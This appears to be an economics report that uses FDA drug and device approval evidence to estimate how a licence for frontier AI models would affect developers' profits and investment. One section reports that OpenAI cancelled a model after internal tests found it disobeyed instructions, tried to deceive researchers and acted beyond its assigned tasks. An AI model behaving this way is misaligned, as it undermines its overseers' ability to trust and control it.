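Most failures have scientific causes. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of drug failure going back to 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials failed. They attributed 77% of failures to biological causes, such as poor safety or a lack of effect. Some of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing, so they have a reason to stress failures that animal tests did not predict. However, they counted every failure without a stated reason as non-biological, which would lower their figure. The remaining failures include drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons. Chancellor names weak market prospects as a leading cause, particularly in cancer, where many companies develop similar drugs.

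The FDA refuses few applications, but it also affects what sponsors do before they apply. They design Phase III trials to satisfy the agency and abandon drugs that they expect it to reject. Without an approval requirement, some companies would sell drugs that do not work. The requirement costs them those sales, but the drugs appear in the statistics as trial failures rather than as refusals.

A similar pattern could appear under an AI licence. If developers learned what the regulator wanted and withheld models that fell short, the regulator might refuse almost no applications. An observer who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the licence made no difference.

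Because drugs are tested in stages, sponsors can also limit their losses by stopping when a drug fails. Lo's example instead treats the whole $200 million as spent at the start. Given Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs and Chancellor's success rates, a sponsor can expect to spend about $29 million on trials and review for each drug that enters Phase I, compared with $120 million for a drug that goes through every stage.

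The developer of the example model has less chance to do this. Testers can look for warning signs in smaller or partly trained versions, but they cannot test the finished model until the developer has spent its $2 billion. If the regulator then refuses a license, the developer loses almost the whole investment, as if every drug failure came at the end of Phase III.

### Which risks raise the cost of capital

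In standard finance theory, a project with a 95% chance of losing everything need not offer an enormous expected return. An investor can hold shares in hundreds of companies, and one company's failed trial has no bearing on another's, so across enough projects the successes pay for the failures. Investors cannot charge extra for a risk they can remove by buying shares in more companies, because someone who has already spread the risk will accept less. They do require a higher return for risks that hit all their investments together, such as a recession.

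Lo calculates how much investors can reduce risk by spreading their money across drug projects. He measures risk by the standard deviation of yearly returns, which is how widely they vary around their average. A single project in his calculation has an average return of 11.9% a year and a standard deviation of 423%, because the investor either loses everything or gets back about 61 times the money invested. A fund with ten such projects has the same average return and a standard deviation of 134%. With 150 projects, which would cost $30 billion, the standard deviation falls to about 35%.

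These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If they tend to do well or badly together, spreading helps less. The general formula is:

*Spread of the fund = spread of one project × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of projects and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 150 projects and a correlation of 0.1, the spread is about 138%. That is slightly wider than for ten independent projects, and adding thousands more projects would not bring it below 134%.

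A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. Many companies develop drugs that work in the same way, so if one fails, the others probably will too. A change in the FDA's rules or leadership can also affect many applications at once.

Lo suggests that a fund with 150 independent projects could raise most of its money by selling bonds, which biotech firms can rarely do. The fund would have a 98% chance of at least three successes, which together would be worth $36.9 billion in year ten. In early 2021, when similarly safe loans paid 1.64% a year, investors would have lent about $31 billion against that sum, enough to pay for every project. At 5%, they would have lent less than $23 billion, so the plan depends on low interest rates as well as independent trials.

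Spreading money across many drugs also doesn't protect investors from a fall in the average success rate. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates a $12.5 billion fund that invests in many drugs with a mix of borrowed and shareholders' money. Its shareholders earn an average of 12.0% a year, or 10.3% if the simulation cuts the success rate at every stage by a tenth. These cuts compound, so the chance of getting from Phase I to approval falls by more than a quarter.

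A tougher regulator could cause that kind of fall, but whether that would raise the cost of capital depends on who is investing. A fund that holds only drug companies has no protection against a bad year for all of them. An investor with shares in every industry can offset those losses, unless the regulator's decisions tend to coincide with falls in the wider market. Correlation among drugs therefore matters most to specialist funds, which include many of the venture capital funds that back biotech.

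The same reasoning helps check claims about an AI licence. Analysts should account for the risk that a regulator refuses a particular model by lowering the model's probability of success. If they also raise the cost of capital to allow for refusals, they count the same risk twice.

Spreading the risk would be harder for AI than for drugs, however. An investor would not find 150 frontier models to hold, because only a handful of companies build them. Approval outcomes would probably be correlated too, since developers use similar training methods and the regulator would apply the same tests to every model.

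### Why capital costs biotech firms more

If investors can spread the risk of trial failure, biotech firms ought to raise money cheaply. In fact they pay more than large drug companies. The usual estimate of a firm's cost of capital starts with its beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the stock market. A share with a beta of 1 tends to rise and fall as much as the market does, and a share with a beta of 2 tends to move twice as much. The cost of capital is then:

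*Cost of capital = return on a safe investment + beta × extra return that investors expect from shares*

Lo and Thakor assume that the safe investment returns 4% and that the extra return is 6%. The table shows some of their results, and the last column gives the value of Lo's drug project at each rate.

| Company | Type | Beta | Cost of capital | Value of Lo's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Large drug company | 0.22 | 5.3% | +$253 million |
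| Pfizer | Large drug company | 0.73 | 8.4% | +$95 million |
| Sarepta | Biotech | 1.83 | 15.0% | −$76 million |
| Agios | Biotech | 2.03 | 16.2% | −$93 million |

The same drug is a good investment at Eli Lilly's cost of capital and a clear loss at Agios's. Strictly, a company should value a project using the project's risk, not the company's own beta. But a biotech firm with a single drug is hard to distinguish from its project, and it has to raise money at whatever rate investors charge.

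Lo and Thakor attribute the high betas to biotech firms' dependence on selling new shares, which becomes harder when the stock market falls. How well a biotech firm does therefore depends partly on the market, even if its scientific results are unrelated to it.

Moderna's history fits this explanation, though it is weak evidence. The company had raised $2.6 billion before it listed on the stock market in 2018, enough to keep it going through a slump, and Lo and Thakor estimate its beta at only 0.10. But its shares soared in 2020 because of its Covid-19 vaccine, while most other companies suffered, and that alone would lower its beta. All the figures for individual companies date from August 2020, when the pandemic was still distorting share prices.

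The long-run record is more convincing. Lo and Thakor track share indexes for biotech and large drug companies from 1995 to 2020. Biotech's beta averaged more than 1 and was almost always higher than that of large drug companies. The exceptions came when venture capital was plentiful and many firms were going public.

Lo and Thakor mention another explanation, a 1997 model by Myers and Howe in which the future cost of trials acts like a debt. A firm that must keep spending to reach the end of Phase III is like a firm repaying a loan, so its shareholders lose proportionally more when the value of its future drugs falls. Both explanations can be true, and in both, the high cost of capital comes from the years of spending before the first sale.

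An approval requirement may raise a biotech firm's cost of capital mainly by lengthening the time before it has a product to sell, and less through the risk of refusal. An AI licence would then raise the cost of capital less for a developer that can support itself with a product already on sale. A new developer without such a product would be closer to the position of a biotech firm, but would wait months instead of years.

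### Pricing a licence for the example model

The example model costs $2 billion to build and earns $5 billion over its ten months, so it makes $3 billion if it needs no licence. These figures ignore discounting, which makes little difference over such a short life. Raising the cost of capital from 10% to 16% would reduce the present value of the earnings by only about $0.1 billion. For Lo's drug, a similar rise turns a gain into a heavy loss. Even good evidence on biotech's cost of capital is therefore of little use for estimating the cost of licensing a short-lived AI model.

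Delay alone can reduce profit. Suppose the regulator takes three months to review the model while rivals keep releasing better ones. The example model still becomes obsolete on the same date, so it sells for seven months instead of ten. Its revenue is $3.5 billion and its profit is $1.5 billion, half what it would have been without the review.

If rivals have to wait too, every new model, including the one that will eventually replace the example model, arrives three months late. The example model still gets its ten months, but they start later. At a cost of capital of 15% a year, receiving $5 billion three months late costs about $0.17 billion. The same review costs nearly nine times as much when rivals do not wait.

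If rivals keep moving, adding a 20% chance of refusal reduces expected earnings to $2.8 billion and profit to $0.8 billion. The table compares these cases with a few variations.

| Case | Expected earnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| One-month review, rivals keep moving | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Three-month review, rivals wait too | $4.83 billion | $2.83 billion |
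| Three-month review, rivals wait too, 20% chance of refusal | $3.86 billion | $1.86 billion |
| Three-month review, rivals keep moving | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Three-month review, rivals keep moving, 20% chance of a second three-month review | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Three-month review, rivals keep moving, 20% chance of refusal | $2.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Six-month review, rivals keep moving | $2.0 billion | Nothing |

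The case with a second review is closest to what happens with drugs. Repeated reviews hurt an AI developer more than a drug developer, because each one takes up nearly a third of the model's commercial life. By the third attempt, the developer would have one month left to sell the example model.

The 20% figure is only an illustration, since no regulator has ruled on licences for frontier models. With a three-month review during which rivals keep advancing, the developer breaks even if the chance of refusal is about 43%. With no delay, the break-even chance would be 60%. Investors might prefer to put their $2 billion into something else at a much lower risk of refusal.

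Whether rivals wait depends mostly on what the law covers. A rule for every model on sale in the United States would hold back all developers there but not elsewhere. For an American developer with customers around the world, the result would probably fall between the two cases, and closer to the less costly one, where rivals also wait, if most of its income came from the United States. Review times might also vary. A developer whose model waited five months while a competitor's waited two would lose sales even though both had to apply.

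A ten-month review would use up the example model's whole life, but it reduces a drug's value only modestly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying earnings by ten months reduces their value by about 7.6%. The patent also keeps running during the review, so the sponsor loses ten months of protected sales. For a drug that would have earned the same amount every year for ten years, the two effects together reduce its value by about 12%.

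The example model's price leaves out the cost of the tests and the value of using the model inside the company during the wait. It also counts only the developer's money. If the review prevented an accident, other people would benefit, and a full judgement of a licence would have to weigh that benefit against the lost profit.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

Developers sometimes decide not to release their own models. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. No law required the company to withhold the model.

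Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

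In drug-development terms, this was scientific risk, and the failure came late, after OpenAI had trained the model and planned the launch.

There seems to be no public figure for what GPT-6.1 Astra cost to build or what OpenAI expected it to earn. The loss was probably much smaller than a new model's full earnings, because customers who would have bought GPT-6.1 Astra could keep paying for OpenAI's other models. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. OpenAI therefore lost only the extra income that a better model would have brought in. The gap was also short, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI may have reused some of the work on the cancelled model, which would reduce the loss further.

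The example does not allow for this. If the developer had an older model that would keep earning $400 million a month in the new one's place, a refusal would cost $100 million for each month of lost sales instead of $500 million. The prices in the table are therefore close to the most a licence could cost an established developer, and are more realistic for a company with a single model.

The case also affects how much of the refusal risk to attribute to a licence. Suppose the example model's developer would withhold one model in ten on its own judgement, and a regulator would refuse those and another one in ten. The model then has a 20% chance of never reaching customers, but the licence is responsible for only half of that. With a three-month review and rivals that keep advancing, the refusals the licence adds would cost $0.35 billion on average instead of $0.7 billion. This correction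 is hard to estimate, because developers have little reason to announce the models they decide not to release.

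## Predicting how much is invested, and in what

A licence that halves the profit on one model could lead developers to spend less in total, or to spend the same money on different models. Economists have studied both effects in drugs and medical devices, and they disagree more about the effect on total spending.

### Two rival predictions

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that approval rules cut innovation, based on evidence from the 1962 law that made drug firms prove their drugs work. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an account by critics of the agency, he built a statistical model that closely tracked the number of new drugs launched each year before 1962, then used it to estimate that firms would have launched 41 a year afterwards without the law. They actually launched about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, down from about 42 a year over the previous 12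 years. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) argues that requiring approval can increase sales, because it makes firms produce evidence that buyers trust. Its model has one firm, one regulator and many users. Nobody knows the product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate than the regulator. The firm can run up to two tests, which cost money and give public results, before it applies for approval or gives up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can refuse approval.

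In one example that fits the model, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.32. A strong product starts at 0.30 and a weak one at 0.20, so neither qualifies without testing. One good test result raises the strong product to 0.36, while the weak one needs two good results to reach 0.33. Without a regulator, the firm could sell either product immediately and would have little reason to pay for tests.

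Under approval regulation, users choose among products that firms have tested and the regulator has screened. In a model by Carpenter and colleagues, this leads users to buy more and switch more readily to better products, even if approval does little to improve safety. The researchers acknowledge that they leave out some costs of approval. Approval could increase demand in this way, but firms would invest more only if the extra sales outweighed the costs of testing and delay.

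Research on medical devices offers some evidence that buyers value the information. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the American market, where makers of high-risk devices had to show that their products were safe and effective, with the European market, where they note that private certifiers checked only safety. They found signs that the stricter American tests gave users valuable information. They estimated that American policy was about as strict as it should be, counting the benefits to both buyers and sellers, and that Europe would gain from more testing.

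Evidence from drugs cannot easily settle the argument, because the modern industry developed under approval requirements. Peltzman also assumes that nothing else changed after 1962. If chemists were already running out of easy discoveries, he attributed too much of the fall in new drugs to the law. Counting drugs gives a useless product the same weight as a cure. Launches of other new products, such as new combinations of existing drugs, fell from about 298 a year to 94, and some of the lost products probably had little value.

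Researchers have therefore studied smaller changes, such as the FDA relaxing its rules for one type of device or accepting quicker trials for one type of cancer. These comparisons are more reliable than Peltzman's, but they measure the effect of making approval a little cheaper or faster. An AI licence would impose approval on an industry that has developed without it, which is closer to what happened in 1962.

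### When the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Rogers (2025) makes the most detailed of these comparisons in *Regulating the Innovators*, examining 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III, the strictest class, to Class II, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. A survey of 204 mostly young firms put the average cost of satisfying the FDA at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. The move to Class II therefore made approval cheaper, and the move to Class I mostly removed the need for it.

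Rogers's comparison groups included devices with similar earlier records, devices for similar illnesses, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later. For a decade before the moves, patents and submissions followed similar paths in these groups and in the types that moved. Rogers left out the Class III moves that manufacturers requested, where the long-run rise in patents was more than twice as large. Firms probably ask for a change when they already have a product in mind, so including those cases would have exaggerated the effect of the rule.

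| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140% to 315% | Up about 62%, but not clearly in the closest comparison |
| Submissions to the FDA | Up 140% to 315% | Mostly no longer needed |
| Firms entering for the first time | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, possibly more hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61% to 71% |

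The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. The increase took a typical Class III device type from eight patents a year to between 19 and 33, and from one submission a year to between two and four. After the move, about seven new firms entered every ten years, up from one. In Rogers's detailed results, the top of the range for patents and submissions is 337%, slightly above the figure in the summary.

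Submissions jumped as soon as the new rules took effect, while patents rose gradually. Some of the early submissions were probably for products that firms had already developed or were selling in Europe, so the slower rise in patents is better evidence of new research. Later patents received two to three times as many citations and had about twice the market value, so firms do not seem to have been filing trivial ones.

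Firms with the least experience with the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Rogers found no sign that the extra research came at the expense of research on similar device types. But the data do not show whether companies increased their total budgets or moved money from unrelated projects.

Prices did not fall when devices moved to Class II, despite the new competitors. The estimated 32% fall after the move to Class I is uncertain. Rogers used a language model to match 15 device types to the medical procedures that use them, but when human medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was only about 13%.

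One of Rogers's two explanations for why safety improved after the FDA stopped reviewing some devices is legal liability. If a patient sued, the maker of a Class II device could often cite its compliance with FDA rules as a defence. Makers lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I, so injuries could cost them more. Safety improved most among large firms, which have assets a court can seize, while a small firm can escape a large award by going bankrupt. When the FDA removed review for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence left to lose, and safety did not improve.

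The other explanation is that engineers understand how long-used devices fail, so review before sale adds less. Rogers estimates that serious harm does not rise after a move to Class II if the device type has been on the market for at least about 30 years, or after a move to Class I if it has been on the market for at least 63. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to small and varied groups of devices.

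The results apply to established devices that the FDA already thought safe enough for lighter rules. They support Peltzman's prediction for such products but are a weak test of Carpenter's, because buyers had known these devices for decades and did not need approval to know what they were getting. No kind of frontier model has been on sale for ten years, so the case for lighter rules on mature products does not yet apply to AI.

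### The cost of going first

Rogers's results concern improvements to familiar devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device with the firms that followed. The first firm waited 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies had found that the first drug of a kind got through review faster than later ones.

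Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, so the difficulty of understanding a new technology probably explains little of the delay. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code, and these still took longer to approve, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

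The firms lacked a clear account of what the application should contain. After the FDA published guidance, approval times fell by 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 months for other stents, 4.9 months for catheters used to treat heart rhythm problems and 2.8 months for heart valves. Medical software firms have a related problem in Europe. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* finds that a lack of knowledge can keep start-ups out of the market.

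Small firms are less able to afford the wait. They accounted for 6.9% to 17.2% of first entrants in new device markets, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in drugs. Stern's comparison covers only devices the FDA eventually approved, as Stern (2013) pointed out when discussing an early version of the work. It therefore can't show how many new kinds of device were abandoned before approval.

### Quick projects and safe projects

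Approval can also change what firms work on, because some products take much longer to prove than others. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this in cancer drugs. A trial usually has to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so it is quick when patients die soon and slow when they survive for years. A private sponsor ran a three-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

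Cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 follow the same pattern. About 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread through the body, about 10% of whom live for five years. About 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, although far more of these patients live that long and they have more years of life to lose. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers might attract fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because buyers pay less for the drugs. To separate these explanations from the effect of trial length, Budish and colleagues studied blood cancers, for which the FDA accepts blood cell counts as a surrogate endpoint, allowing shorter trials. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. The gap disappeared among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short even without the surrogate. That makes it less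 likely that the gap arose because scientists find blood cancers easier to study.

Budish and colleagues also compared private and public funding. When the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Public funders prefer quick results too, but companies prefer them more. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer either used a surrogate endpoint or relied mainly on public money. The researchers estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because trials were slow. Companies' stronger preference for quick results doesn't account for all of that loss, since even a government that cared only about patients would put more money into research that finished sooner.

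Approval requirements bias investment toward drugs with shorter trials only when combined with other factors. Longer trials use up more of a drug's patent, and investors may also be too impatient. Budish and colleagues could not separate these two causes. Measuring a surrogate outcome instead of survival can reduce the bias, but only if the surrogate predicts survival, and firms can game a poor one.

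*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) found that risk also steers money away from new ideas. It compared the chemical structure of each drug candidate with those of all earlier ones. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their structure with an earlier one. A candidate that was one standard deviation more novel than others for the same disease was 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10% more, even after accounting for the higher chance of failure.

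Krieger and colleagues asked why firms don't develop more novel drugs if those drugs are worth more. They studied the introduction of Medicare's drug benefit, which raised the expected income of firms that sold drugs to older people. The firms that gained most developed more novel drugs, with no clear rise in close copies of existing drugs. The new projects included drugs for children, so the firms were not just responding to demand from older customers. The response was strongest among listed firms that had held little cash.

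Krieger and colleagues conclude that even large companies avoid risky projects because a failure could force them to raise expensive outside money. This avoidance harms society as well as the firms, because other researchers learn more from novel candidates than from minor variations, as Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*. A novel drug may fail in patients under any rules, but an approval requirement can turn that failure into a total loss, which increases the advantage of having cash.

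### Moving abroad

Firms can respond to approval rules by changing where they work and where they sell first. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, reviewed 93 documents on Europe's stricter device rules, which came into force in stages after 2017. Certification typically takes 19 to 22 months, and more manufacturers now say in surveys that they launch outside Europe first. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming the rules, so a count of launches would be stronger evidence.

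Investment in Europe has not collapsed. Azamatov and colleagues found that sales of the most heavily regulated devices were growing by around 5% a year, while digital health products and wearables, which mostly face lighter rules, grew faster. The rules may be pushing money toward less regulated products, or more people may simply want wearables. An economic model in the review estimated that giving the riskiest devices three extra years of protection from copies would increase development aimed at Europe by about 13%, or by 5.6% when the model included the American market as well. From February 2027, the bodies that certify devices in Europe will face binding time limits.

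Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, reported in July that the United States was still losing clinical trials to China, and that the government had a plan called Operation Trialblazer to speed up early research. A trial can move to another country because hospitals there enrol patients faster or because permission to start comes sooner.

A firm that moves its trials to China makes its research cheaper or quicker, but it still needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug in the United States. A firm that launches first in another country only postpones its application at home. A firm can avoid an approval requirement only by giving up the home market, and few drug companies can do without American patients.

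### How AI developers would probably respond

A licence requirement would probably reduce total spending on frontier models, by an amount that depends on how many planned models are only just worth building. If a review takes three months and rivals are not delayed, a model with a ten-month life loses 30% of its earnings. A model that costs $2 billion to build would then need expected earnings of $2.86 billion before the delay to break even. The example model would earn $5 billion without the requirement, so its developer would still build it. Developers would cancel $2 billion models that they expected to earn between $2 billion and $2.86 billion. If every developer had to wait, the break-even point would rise only to about $2.07 billion.

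As a rough check, Budish and colleagues estimate from cancer research that a one-year change in the time to market changes research spending by 7% to 23%. One year is a tenth of the commercial life of a drug with ten years of sales, and one month is the same share for the example model. By that comparison, a three-month review would cut investment by between a fifth and a half if rivals kept advancing. The upper end seems too high for companies that are racing one another and can use a new model internally while they wait.

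Licensing could add some demand by building trust, as Carpenter's model predicts. But frontier models already sell well without a licence, so the new demand would have to come from cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. They would buy more only if they believed the regulator's evaluations covered the failures they worry about, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to test for many of those.

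A licence is likely to favour updates over new designs if updates face a lighter check. Suppose the developer of the example model could instead spend $0.5 billion improving its old model, then earn $300 million a month for ten months without a new review, for a profit of $2.5 billion. Without a licensing requirement, the new model is the better choice because it would make $3 billion. If rivals keep advancing during a three-month review, the new model would make only $1.5 billion, so the update would be more profitable.

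The first developer to submit a new design would also face the problem Stern found. If a three-month review took 34% longer, the developer would lose about one more month of sales, worth $500 million. A regulator could avoid much of this delay by publishing the application requirements before the law takes effect. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends laying several foundations before requiring approval for frontier models.

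Delay also reduces the money available for risky research, since developers pay for new models partly with income from old ones. The $1.5 billion that the example model loses in a three-month review would pay for three-quarters of another model like it. If AI companies behave like the drug firms that Krieger and colleagues studied, they would cut unfamiliar designs first. A regulator might welcome that, because it would understand the remaining models better, but any safer designs among those cut would be lost too.

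The bias toward quick tests should be weaker in AI than in cancer research, because most model evaluations take days or weeks. It would return if the regulator wanted long-term evidence, such as how a model affects its users over a year. A developer could not gather that evidence before releasing a model with a ten-month commercial life.

**Models below the threshold.** If the licence applied only above a certain amount of training computation, developers would have a reason to stay just below it. With a three-month review and rivals that keep advancing, the example model earns $3.5 billion. A smaller model that needed no licence would earn more than that if it kept just over 70% of the larger one's monthly revenue, and it would probably cost less to build. Device makers had a similar incentive to choose products in less strictly regulated classes, but they could not make a pacemaker a low-risk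 device. AI developers can adjust the size of a model much more easily, so the effect may be stronger for AI. A threshold based on tested capability would be harder to avoid this way.

**Internal use.** Developers could offset part of the lost sales by using a new model for their own coding and research during the review. If that work were worth $100 million a month to the developer of the example model, a three-month wait would cost $1.2 billion instead of $1.5 billion. Some developers might keep their most capable models to themselves for longer and sell weaker ones. Few could keep all their models internal, because they need income from customers to pay for the next one. A rule that covered only sales would leave the riskiest models with the least outside scrutiny.

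**Downloadable foreign models.** A developer that moved abroad would still need a licence to sell its model in the United States, but it could let anyone download the model without selling it there. People already get around drug approval in a similar way. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA's costs and benefits should count the many patients who turn to treatments outside its control, some of them unsafe, while waiting for an approved one.

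The law could bar American companies from using unlicensed models, including downloaded ones, and bar cloud providers from running them for customers. Private users could still run them on their own computers. Developers who give models away earn little from these users directly, so the licence might not attract much new investment to such models. But if 10% of the example model's customers switched to a free foreign model during a three-month review and never came back, its developer would lose another $350 million.

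## Allowing for an unpredictable regulator

The calculations so far treat the chance of refusal as fixed, but it can change while a product is in development, because the regulator's staff, leaders and standards change. Lo's drug project had a 5% chance of approval and an expected value of $37 million. If the regulator went back on its own advice and refused one in ten of the drugs it would otherwise approve, the chance would fall to 4.5% and the project's value to about $13 million, although the drug would be just as good.

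### How regulator risk differs from scientific risk

A failed trial usually damages one drug, or a handful that work the same way, but a change at the regulator affects every sponsor with an application pending. If new leaders at the FDA pushed Chancellor's 91.8% pass rate at review down to 80%, every drug awaiting a decision would lose about 13% of its expected value at once, however good its trials were. Holding more drugs does little to reduce a risk they all share, as the correlation formula showed.

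Regulator risk also comes late. By the time a sponsor applies for approval, it has passed its last chance to stop early and has spent about $129 million, at the average costs given earlier. It can't recover any of that if the agency changes its mind.

Better research lowers scientific risk, but it can't reduce a sponsor's uncertainty about who will run the FDA in three years. To prepare, the sponsor can hold more cash, get the agency's advice in writing, or run a stricter trial than the agency requires. Running stricter trials can cancel out a reform. The FDA's new default of one pivotal trial saves a sponsor about $33 million, but a sponsor that expects the next commissioner to restore the old standard may run the second trial anyway.

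It is often hard to say which risk caused a refusal. Weak evidence leaves reviewers more room to disagree, and a new official who rejects a poorly designed trial may be right about the science. The investor still bears regulator risk if the agency had accepted that design before the trial began.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but the FDA also lost staff through early retirement. In November 2026 Bilodeau found that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, and that drug developers were finding the FDA harder to deal with. Nathan Downing, a lawyer who advises drug developers, did not expect the shortage to ease soon.

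The FDA has had four appointments to its top job in under two years. Sara Brenner, a former member of the agency's device staff, was acting commissioner in early 2025, until Marty Makary took over that April. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, stood in. In August President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, but the White House withdrew the nomination in November because few senators supported it, according to Gardner (2026) in *The week in charts*. On November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Brenner acting commissioner again. Gardner reported the next day that some analysts expect no permanent chief before Trump's term ends.

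The heads of the FDA's centres, who make many decisions on individual drugs, have changed just as often. George Tidmarsh ran the drug centre from July 2025 until he resigned that November. His successor, Richard Pazdur, announced his retirement about three weeks after taking the post. At the biologics centre, Prasad started in May 2025, left at the end of July, came back within two weeks and was due to leave again at the end of April 2026.

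Some sponsors reported that the FDA had reversed its advice. In July 2025 the agency rejected a skin cancer therapy from the biotech firm Replimune, partly because its main trial had no comparison group. Replimune replied that the FDA had not raised the problems cited in the rejection letter during the middle and late stages of the review. In November 2025 uniQure said the FDA had earlier agreed to accept a comparison with outside patient records as the main evidence in an application for its Huntington's disease gene therapy, but no longer did.

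Both accounts come from companies with an interest in blaming the FDA. Trials without a control group provide weak evidence, so the officials may have been right to want more. But the companies had spent years and large sums on a design they believed the agency would consider, and they would probably have chosen another if they had known the officials would want more evidence.

The FDA also began to treat some sponsors much better than others. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, which promised a decision in one or two months for drugs that served national priorities, such as moving manufacturing to the United States. Cutting a review from ten months to two raises the value of a drug with ten years of level sales by about 11%, assuming a 10% cost of capital. The FDA's older "priority" review depends on whether a drug would improve treatment, which a sponsor can judge for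 itself. National priorities are broader and easier for an administration to redefine, so investors must guess which companies officials will favour. A company without a voucher may also reach the market after a competitor that has one.

In October 2026 the agency tried to make its reviews of rare-disease drugs more predictable. On October 14 it announced a framework meant to make those reviews more flexible (Jensen 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). One analyst thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game" about approval. But flexible reviews aren't necessarily predictable, because a reviewer with more freedom to accept unusual evidence also has more freedom to reject it. The framework will help investors only if reviewers apply it consistently.

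Despite this turnover, the FDA met nearly all its deadlines for the novel drugs it approved in 2025. An investor who watched only review times would have missed the changes in what the agency would accept.

### What investors said

The trade association BIO interviewed 58 people who make investment decisions at private biopharma funds. Of these, 64% had reduced investment because of FDA budget cuts and 67% because of tariffs. Just over half expected trouble raising new venture funds, and 41% consistently stressed the need for clear and stable rules.

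BIO lobbies for stable rules and more federal money, so it had a reason to want these answers. Even if BIO chose the 58 investors at random, the 64% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. At least 31% of the investors must have blamed both tariffs and the FDA, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. It also shows how many investors cut their spending, but not by how much. If all the investors were the same size, and 64% cut their spending by a tenth while the rest raised theirs by a fifth, total funding would rise by about 1%.

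AllMind's *Rare disease advocacy group urges Trump administration to restore FDA clarity*, an automated news summary, reports that 84% of surveyed biotech investors had reduced, paused or ended rare-disease investments amid uncertainty about the FDA. It also reports that about two-thirds of biotech companies had found it harder to raise money over the previous year. These figures are too poorly documented to support a forecast. The summary does not identify the pollster or give the sample size, and the figures appear beside an appeal for clearer regulation from about 100 advocacy groups, executives and investors.

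The decisions listed in the same summary explain the worry better. In 2025 the biologics centre approved five rare-disease drugs and rejected four. In the first quarter of 2026 it approved one and rejected two, while the drug centre approved eight and rejected two. The numbers are small, and many of the biologics centre's products are gene therapies tested in tiny trials, so the gap between the centres may reflect weaker evidence as much as stricter officials.

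### What investors did

Biotech as a whole has done much better than the surveys suggest. The SPDR S&P Biotech ETF, a fund that tracks American biotech shares, fell until April 2025 but ended the year about a third higher than it began. Total funding dipped in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute. In November 2026, the Wall Street analysts quoted in *Biopharma likely to climb higher after 'blue wave,' analysts say* (Gardner, 2026) expected the sector's "broader recovery" to continue. Earlier that year, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring told Axios that unexpected FDA decisions could hurt investment and deals, as in the first half of 2025.

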